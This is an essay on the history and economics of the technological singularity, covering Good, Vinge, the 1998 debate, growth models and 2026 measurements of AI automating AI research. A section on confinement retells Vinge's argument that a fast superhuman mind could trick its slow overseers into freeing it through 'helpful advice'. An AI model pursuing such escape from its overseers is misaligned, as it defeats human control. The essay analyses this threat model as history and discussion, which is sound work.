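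The IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a 1998 recipient of its Computer Pioneer Award. But nobody read the biography out at the ceremony, and the evidence for its wording comes from Barrat, who got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend. Barrat is careless with details. He says Good was born in 1915 and evaluated the Perceptron in 1960, while the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* gives 1916 and a consultancy in 1958 and 1959. He also places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley instead of Hut 8. But these errors are in Barrat's own narration, and he quotes the biography directly from a named person's copy, so the quoted lines are probably genuine.

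Barrat calls the passage a U-turn, which is too strong. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in his first account of the explosion, and in 1965 he wrote that the human race might become redundant. In the biography he didn't withdraw his argument that machines would design better machines, but he had changed his mind about the outcome for people and about rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called "a possible route to world government".

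## Vinge's singularity as a limit on prediction

Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge started from a more practical problem in writing science fiction. He found that he couldn't decide what happened next once a story contained minds much greater than his own.

In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that what came afterwards would be as hard to see into as the middle of a black hole. He thought this problem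 already troubled a number of science fiction writers, since anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

### Where extrapolation stops

A writer describing the year 2100 can extend the trends in rocket speeds or the cost of computing. Predicting what people will do with the rockets is harder, but the writer shares their motives and abilities and can make a reasonable guess. Such guesses fail when minds greater than the writer's make the decisions, because the writer would have to think of their inventions before describing them. A trend in computer hardware might therefore show when such minds could appear, but not what they will do or what will result from their choices.

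Vinge's 1993 paper describes an abrupt limit on prediction, "an opaque wall across the future", whereas ordinary forecasts gradually become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away. To Vinge, even an interplanetary empire now seemed to lie beyond the wall, because superhuman minds would probably arrive first.

Vinge's argument still allows some predictions about minds greater than ours. A club chess player can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, but not which moves the grandmaster will make, since anyone who could predict those would play as well as the grandmaster. If people know a greater mind's goals, they can predict some of its results without understanding its methods.

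Vinge's stories stay within this limit on prediction. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence, the highest level a human author can follow. For later novels he invented the "Slow Zone", a region where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, as he explained in 1998. This allowed him to write about the distant future with characters a reader can understand.

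Vinge repeatedly denied that by "singularity" he meant something that becomes infinite, though in 1998 he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) traced the name to mathematics and physics. In mathematics a singularity is a place where a function loses some regularity, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly. A growth curve that is finite at every date can therefore have a singularity in his sense, if the minds responsible for the growth come to exceed human ones.

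### What Vinge made of Ulam's sentence

While preparing the NASA paper, Vinge looked for people who had anticipated his idea, and he quoted Ulam's sentence about a singularity in human history. He attributed the view in that sentence to von Neumann, but thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that they both described a situation nobody could know in advance, but that von Neumann attributed it to very advanced technology, while he attributed it to technology that "creates something that is smarter than human".

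The difference matters because Vinge expected technical progress without superhuman minds to produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age. New devices would pile up faster than people could use them, and then improvement would slow down. Stent wrote that developing a transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

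This reading fits Ulam's text, which does not mention machine intelligence. It also makes Vinge's definition much narrower than Ulam's. A century of accelerating change that transformed human life would satisfy Ulam's description, but Vinge would not count it as a singularity if people were still the most intelligent beings.

### Four routes

Good had written only about machines, but Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. He thought that having several possible routes was another reason to be confident that one would succeed.

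| Route | What becomes superhuman | Vinge's examples or comments in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent computers | A machine that is "awake" | If people can build a human equivalent, something better will follow shortly |
| Networks | A large computer network together with its users | The Usenet "group mind" that helped people keep complicated systems running |
| Interfaces | A person working very closely with a computer | Chess teams of a person and a program; a link into the optic nerve carrying a million bits a second |
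| Biology | A person with an improved brain | No detailed proposal |

Vinge called the second and third routes "intelligence amplification". He thought they were very likely easier than building an intelligent machine, because the hardest problems are already solved in human beings. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended research on tools that let the user and the program guide each other, and on "Rules of Order" that would let teams linked by computer use each member's expertise without the usual clash of egos.

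He had hoped that this would also be safer, since people would take part in the change. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human one.

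Vinge acknowledged that the first three of the four routes depend largely on better hardware, so a failure to improve hardware would set all three back.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished minds that surpass human minds by being faster from those that surpass them by being better. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running at high speed. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than greater speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of "doggy living."

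The limit on prediction applies in full only to strongly superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman mind thinks thoughts that people could also have, given enough time. It could surprise them with how much it did in a short time, but they could follow its reasoning afterwards, even if that took centuries. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he based his own guesses about the future on the strong kind.

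Those guesses mostly concern identity. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at rates far beyond speech, and to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves to suit the problem. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate, lasting selves might then no longer apply. Such a specific forecast is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know anything about what follows the singularity.

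### Can people confine a superhuman mind?

Drexler, who had proposed molecular assemblers, agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be possible and would threaten the human position. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could confine such machines, physically or with built-in rules, and examine their results before using them. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and argued that confinement could not work, even against the weak kind of superhumanity.

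Vinge imagined a person shut in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge thought that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks is more than 50,000 years at that speed.

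Speed helps the prisoner prepare the advice, but it doesn't make the masters act on it. They can take a month to check a single suggestion, while the prisoner waits some 80,000 years of subjective time for a reply. Drexler's position is therefore strongest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a simple program can check every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Advice on running a company or designing a drug is much harder to check, since its harmful effects might show up only after people had followed it. If the masters accept only what they can fully check, they are safer but give up much of what they built the machine for.

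Vinge objected to built-in rules because of the same trade-off. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", so competitors would prefer the dangerous ones. This assumes that safety always reduces ability. A machine that ignores its owner's wishes is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so buyers have a reason to want some rules. Vinge's argument is much more convincing for rules that mainly protect other people, because buyers have less reason to pay for them.

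### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

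In 1955, von Neumann had made a similar case against banning dangerous technologies. Vinge explains why a country that stopped alone would put itself at a disadvantage, but he doesn't show that countries acting together must fail. Their success would depend on how well they could detect cheating. Vinge also assumes throughout that being first is an advantage, although by his own account the winner might lose control of what it had built. A government that believed this would have much less reason to race.

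In 1998 Vinge described how a race for superintelligence could go wrong. Two states run secret programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with improving technology, and the race shortens to "final hours where very big chances are taken". He thought this might be a real extinction event.

In 1993, Vinge concluded that people couldn't prevent the singularity but could affect how it began, as a small disturbance determines where an avalanche starts. He admitted that it might not be clear how best to influence it.

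### The objections of 1998

Vinge stated the idea most boldly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, part of which Elon University has preserved, when he said that after superhuman machines "things are completely unknowable". The economist Robin Hanson thought that remarks like this discouraged people from analysing the future at all, and in 1998 he organised a debate about it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists 34 people he invited to comment, including Good, Drexler, Dyson and Tipler, who did not contribute. Thirteen others did. Vinge answered each of them, and an open discussion by email followed from 6 to 20 September.

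Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match a human mind. Most of the critics discussed here accepted that they could, but disputed his claim that what followed would be unknowable. Hanson argued that people could understand superhuman minds better than goldfish understand people, because goldfish can't think in abstractions at all. A creature that can should be able to understand higher minds in a general way, if slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that much could be predicted from the values people gave to such machines, and that if several of them competed, ordinary economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the machines would still have to obey the laws of physics.

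Selection is another constraint. If machines copy themselves and compete for limited energy and materials, those that put more effort into surviving and copying will tend to become more common, however intelligent they all are. An observer can predict this without understanding the machines' reasoning.

Finney (1998), a participant in the email discussion, used the comparison with insects to argue that human beings might get some simple predictions right about minds far beyond them. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its instincts include a simple model of the world in which large animals are dangerous. This model works for people, who sometimes catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have flourished alongside people for the same reason.

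The cockroach example also shows that a forecast can be right about most of a greater mind's behaviour and still miss the part that matters most to the forecaster. The cockroach's instincts did not prepare it for insecticide, which is a product of human abilities it can't model.

Vinge conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed" picture increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. That part would make decisions much as people do, using the results of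 an enormous amount of unconscious work, and from outside the mind would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, preferred to call the singularity a horizon. People whose own intelligence was growing would see further and further, so the horizon would always stay ahead of them. Vinge agreed that this description suited someone who became superhuman, but he thought it assumed that they remained the same person. One could also describe a child as an enhanced four-cell embryo, but few people would find that natural.

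### The dispute about speed

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might become incomprehensible over a billion years. Vinge was suggesting that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, a far more radical claim that needed its own defence.

Vinge defended his claim with an analogy. Before people existed, life solved problems by natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world and at its speed. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such experiments faster than brains do should bring another jump of the same kind.

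Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years though human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became enormously faster during the twentieth century, yet the rate of economic growth hardly changed. Finney replied that computers might have been too weak to matter, since their total power was tiny compared with all human brains. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

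Finney's reply is reasonable, and it means that the twentieth century was a poor test. But Vinge's analogy still gives only a direction, and he did not supply a rate. Hanson finally wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) had used historical trends to suggest that a shift to much faster economic growth might be about a century and a half away.

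### What failure would look like

Vinge described in detail how he might be wrong. In September 1998 he ranked a very sudden singularity as the most likely outcome and no singularity at all as the second most likely. He thought software was the most plausible obstacle. Half as a joke, he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this rule, a millionfold increase in hardware power would improve software only six times as much as a tenfold increase.

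Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, set out what people would see if this were true:

- Programmers go on writing software by the usual engineering methods, and ambitious projects fail so badly that their owners can only walk away.
- Large automated systems cause spectacular accidents. A human air traffic controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point.
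- Demand for better hardware falls because nobody can make use of it. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though physics would allow further progress.
- Simple, regular hardware such as data storage stagnates last, leaving very good entertainment and huge databases that nobody can properly exploit.

Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their retirement homes, asking where the singularity was. He sketched three scenarios for the longer run: a return to nuclear confrontation, a peaceful golden age, and a cycle of collapse and recovery. He thought the cycle was much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome that wasn't a catastrophe.

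In 1998 Vinge also said that the singularity was probably coming if people began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches" instead of conventional programming. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms used for animals.

The evidence favours Vinge on this test. Programmers do not write the detailed workings of the large neural networks behind today's most capable AI systems, and the networks' answers can vary between runs. Developers have also found uses for enormous amounts of new hardware. This took longer than he guessed, but the software failure he feared most has not stopped AI.

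### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

In the 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

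Vinge based this range mainly on hardware. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected computers to match the power of a human brain between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes in about 15 years and the second in about 50, around 2042. Vinge's range almost matches the majority's. It left little time to develop the software, although he expected that to be "a tricky process" requiring hardware well beyond the brain's.

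The thirty-year forecast was wrong, because no machine, network or enhanced person had reached that level by March 2023. The range from 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. As of December 2026, AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. They are plainly superhuman in some kinds of intellectual work. They don't yet surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard Vinge used in 2007, and their developers still rely on human researchers.

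Of Vinge's four routes, intelligent computers are far ahead, although he had thought it very likely that intelligence amplification would be easier. Progress has also been more gradual than in the outcome he ranked first. In 2005 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a "soft takeoff", which would last years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Developments up to late 2026 look more like the early part of a soft takeoff, but they don't rule out a sudden change later. Vinge thought such a change might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic!"

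## When machine self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

Vinge's hard and soft takeoffs differ in how much each improvement helps to bring about the next one. A single equation covers both, as well as the case where progress slows down:

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

A is technical ability, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the speed at which ability grows. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and the exponent e (not the number 2.718) determines how the pace changes afterwards. Dividing both sides by A gives the yearly growth rate, cA^e. Each time A doubles, this rate doubles if e = 1, stays the same if e = 0 and halves if e = −1.

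To solve the equation, put everything containing A on one side and add up the changes from a starting value of 1:

A = (1 − e·c·t)^(−1/e)

When e is 0 this formula doesn't work, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A = exp(ct). When e is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e·c), and A becomes infinite at that date. When e is negative, the bracket keeps growing and A is finite forever. With c = 0.1, the values are:

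| Year | e = 1 | e = 0.1 | e = 0 | e = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 1.9 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| 50 | no value | 1,024 | 148 | 6 |
| Year of infinity | 10 | 100 | never | never |

The sign of e determines whether there is a finite-time singularity, and its size determines when. If e is 0.1, the curve reaches infinity in a century, but after nine years it is only 4 per cent above exponential growth, a difference too small to detect in ordinary data.

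The exponent e combines two opposite effects. Better technology makes researchers more productive, or supplies more of them if the researchers are machines. But progress also uses up the easy discoveries, so later ones take more work. Suppose software does all the research, and doubling its ability doubles the research effort. If a 10 per cent improvement then takes twice as much effort as it did before the doubling, it takes the same amount of time, and e is 0. If it takes one and a half times as much effort, the growth rate rises by a third, and e is about 0.4. If it takes four times as much, the growth rate halves, and e is −1.

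The three cases differ in their return to research, r, which is the number of times ability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. It is 1, about 1.7 and 0.5, respectively. When machines do all the research, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Good's premises include no assumption about r.

### A population that became infinite on a Friday

The best-known use of the equation is about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a population with constant birth and death rates, which grows exponentially. They then let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, on the argument that people can communicate and so work together against nature, which makes a larger population better at surviving. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that they fitted this model to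 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and that the best value of e was about 1. Their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The bracket reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
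| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

For thirty years the world's population ran ahead of the forecast. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby reported this in *Science* in 1987 ("World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule"), and Willms found it still true in 1994. Population then fell behind the forecast. The formula puts the yearly growth rate at roughly one divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 9 per cent in 2016. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

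*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, blames the failure on the lack of any limit on resources. The model does lack one, but scarcity isn't what slowed population growth. People were on average better fed in 2000 than in 1960. They had fewer children as they became richer and better educated and as more of their children survived. More people did go on producing more technology, but the technology stopped producing more people, which broke the feedback loop at a link the fit had taken for granted. (Had nothing else intervened, the length of a pregnancy would have.)

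The precise date was also less well founded than it looked. According to the same page, a curve that reaches infinity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is adjusted.

### From people to machines

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) considered machines that take over from people the work of improving machines. Ray Solomonoff was one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning and had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He assumed that machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists would take four years to double their own speed. The next doubling would take two years, the one after that one year, then six months, and so on. These times add up to eight years, and he called the end of that period the "infinity point". This pattern corresponds to e = 1 in the growth equation.

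Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that his equations would stop being valid before that date. He was also unsure when the process would start, expecting a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035 and self-improving AI five to ten years after that. His argument is weakest where he assumes that machines working twice as fast would halve the time to the next doubling. This is true only if the second doubling takes no more work than the first.

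In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), fitted a version of the equation to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. His version includes random shocks, so it produces a spread of possible histories instead of one curve. The best-fitting value of e was about 0.55, which means that the growth rate tended to rise by 46 per cent each time output doubled. The median year in which the model's output became infinite was 2047.

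Roodman didn't expect infinite output, and took the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than a few generations of steady growth make it look. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the model could also produce a collapse. His fit has the same weaknesses as von Foerster's. The early figures are guesses, and world growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the 1960s, although the fit implies that it should have kept rising.

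Higher incomes stopped leading to more children in the twentieth century, but an AI company with more revenue can buy more computers and run more automated researchers on them. This is why economists now ask about r for AI software in particular. In an industrial explosion, machines make more machines, whereas here the software may improve while the number of chips stays the same.

### Estimates of the return to software research

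In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought assumed that r for AI software lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median gives acceleration, but a substantial part of the range doesn't. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

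Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, algorithms must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, which means that a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

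Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic to estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to reach the threshold, which would have required productivity to rise about tenfold over the same 16 points.

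This conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithms that run from 1.5 times to 10 times. If everything else in their calculation stays the same, the threshold moves a long way:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
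| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. The figure for research inputs is also uncertain, and only the companies have the data to settle it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would bring r back down.

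Steady growth in the index isn't evidence of self-sustaining progress either. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But companies were adding staff and chips throughout. If the loop were self-sustaining, progress would still accelerate after they stopped adding them, and nobody has tested this.

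A strong loop can also weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost one unit, and AI makes only the second a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.01, and further improvements to the second process can save at most another 0.01. Some algorithms also have limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", periods when e is positive until another step becomes the bottleneck.

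They also expect the spurts to begin with work that is easy to check. AI might rapidly get better at optimizing code and proving theorems, and so at improving its own training, while affecting the rest of the economy much less.

### Chips, experiments and the limits on speed

An AI researcher who has an idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. More researchers with the same number of chips must share them, so many people doubt that automated researchers alone could cause an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument using a standard formula from economics. If labour L and computing power K count equally, the pace of research is

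(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, each is essential, and with K fixed the pace has a maximum. Setting K to 1 gives these multiples of today's pace:

| Automated researchers compared with today's labour | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 18 | 10 | 2.0 |
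| 1,000,000 times | 109 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |

Forethought uses ρ = −0.2, which caps progress at about 30 times today's pace even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At that pace, ten years of progress would take four months. At ρ = −1, automation could at most double the pace. The possible speedup therefore depends almost entirely on ρ, and attempts to measure it have failed so far. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the cost of researchers relative to chips at AI companies, and got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

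If researchers can rely on small experiments, better algorithms ease the shortage of chips, because each chip can run more experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, reports that the main constraint on small experiments is the time it takes to write the code, which AI can cut. AI could also catch subtle bugs and allocate chips better. But the paper also reports that some algorithms work well in large models and not in small ones, so testing them still takes a large run and a long wait.

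Past algorithmic progress may be a misleading guide to what better algorithms could achieve without more chips. Much of the measured gain appears only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. They also offer the opposite explanation, that companies looked for methods that suit large models because they knew they would have more chips every year, and might have found other methods if the chips had run out.

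Even with plenty of chips, adding researchers may help less than the formula implies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory can always double output by doing what the first one does, but a research team that repeats another team's work only produces the same paper again, which is worth almost nothing. To be useful, a million automated researchers must divide a problem into a million different parts, and some parts can't start until others have finished. This constraint matters less for a smaller number of faster or better researchers, which is closer to what Good had in mind.

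OpenAI's records contain a small piece of evidence that the supply of chips was already limiting its research. In August 2026, security restrictions cut the computing power going to experiments on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power almost at once, so researchers evidently had worthwhile experiments waiting for chips.

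### What OpenAI measured

That figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026. A second instalment, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. Together they are the most detailed account any company has given of AI doing its research.

For September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

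The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the November headline result that agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that take researchers two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 worth of agents a day.

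The success rate of 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they expected agents to manage, so it doesn't measure the share of research that agents do. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks, so the overall success rate may understate the progress. An AI classifier may also mark other AI systems too generously. Research also has many steps, and if agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would finish only twice as fast.

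OpenAI itself warned that the overall pace of research "likely won't keep pace" with its measurements, and one of its charts may already show this. In a comment on the website LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observed that researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips would explain this, but so would larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case the number of experiments would be a poor measure of progress.

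### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If chips limit research, choosing better experiments is worth as much as having more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run has 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

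Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and each model was compared with the best expert attempt. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) |
| Doubling time before December 2025 | 14 months |
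| Doubling time since December 2025 | 3 months (1.7 to 5.0) |
| Doubling time of the final score | 14.6 months, with no change of pace |
| Average cost of a run, Opus 5.5 | $282 |
| Average cost of a run, human expert | $9,123 |

The two doubling times for recent models seem to conflict because they measure different things. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a score that the expert can also reach, and the final score measures how far the model gets by the end. Models have rapidly become faster at reaching expert results but have moved beyond them at the same rate as before. The final score may well be more important for an intelligence explosion, since each generation has to find improvements that nobody has found yet.

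The models' solutions support the same conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several, a few changed a known method, and none contained a new component. Nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything in their final submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to do so. The strongest experts had one clear advantage. They measured at the start how much results vary by chance and ignored later gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

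TasteVal is also tidier than research usually is, because the problem is given, scoring is quick and reliable, and everything fits on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model's lead over guessing is small, and it is based on only 92 pairs.

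Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month trend into the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left out the choice of experiments. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself for most of the plausible range of values. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. The result also assumes that skill on one chip improves as fast as skill in a company's largest experiments, an assumption nobody has tested.

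There are some signs that progress has already sped up at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. dprkay (2026) re-plotted it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. The jump could come simply from training a larger model. The steeper line is more suggestive, but it is based on few models and doesn't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips.

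*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence can't resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

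### Forecasts

Forecasts circulating in November 2026 ranged from a small chance of any great acceleration this decade to superintelligence before the end of 2028.

The most sceptical forecasts are also the oldest. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple in pace by 2029. They answered before the break in the TasteVal trend and before coding agents took over much of the work at AI companies, so they might well give higher figures now.

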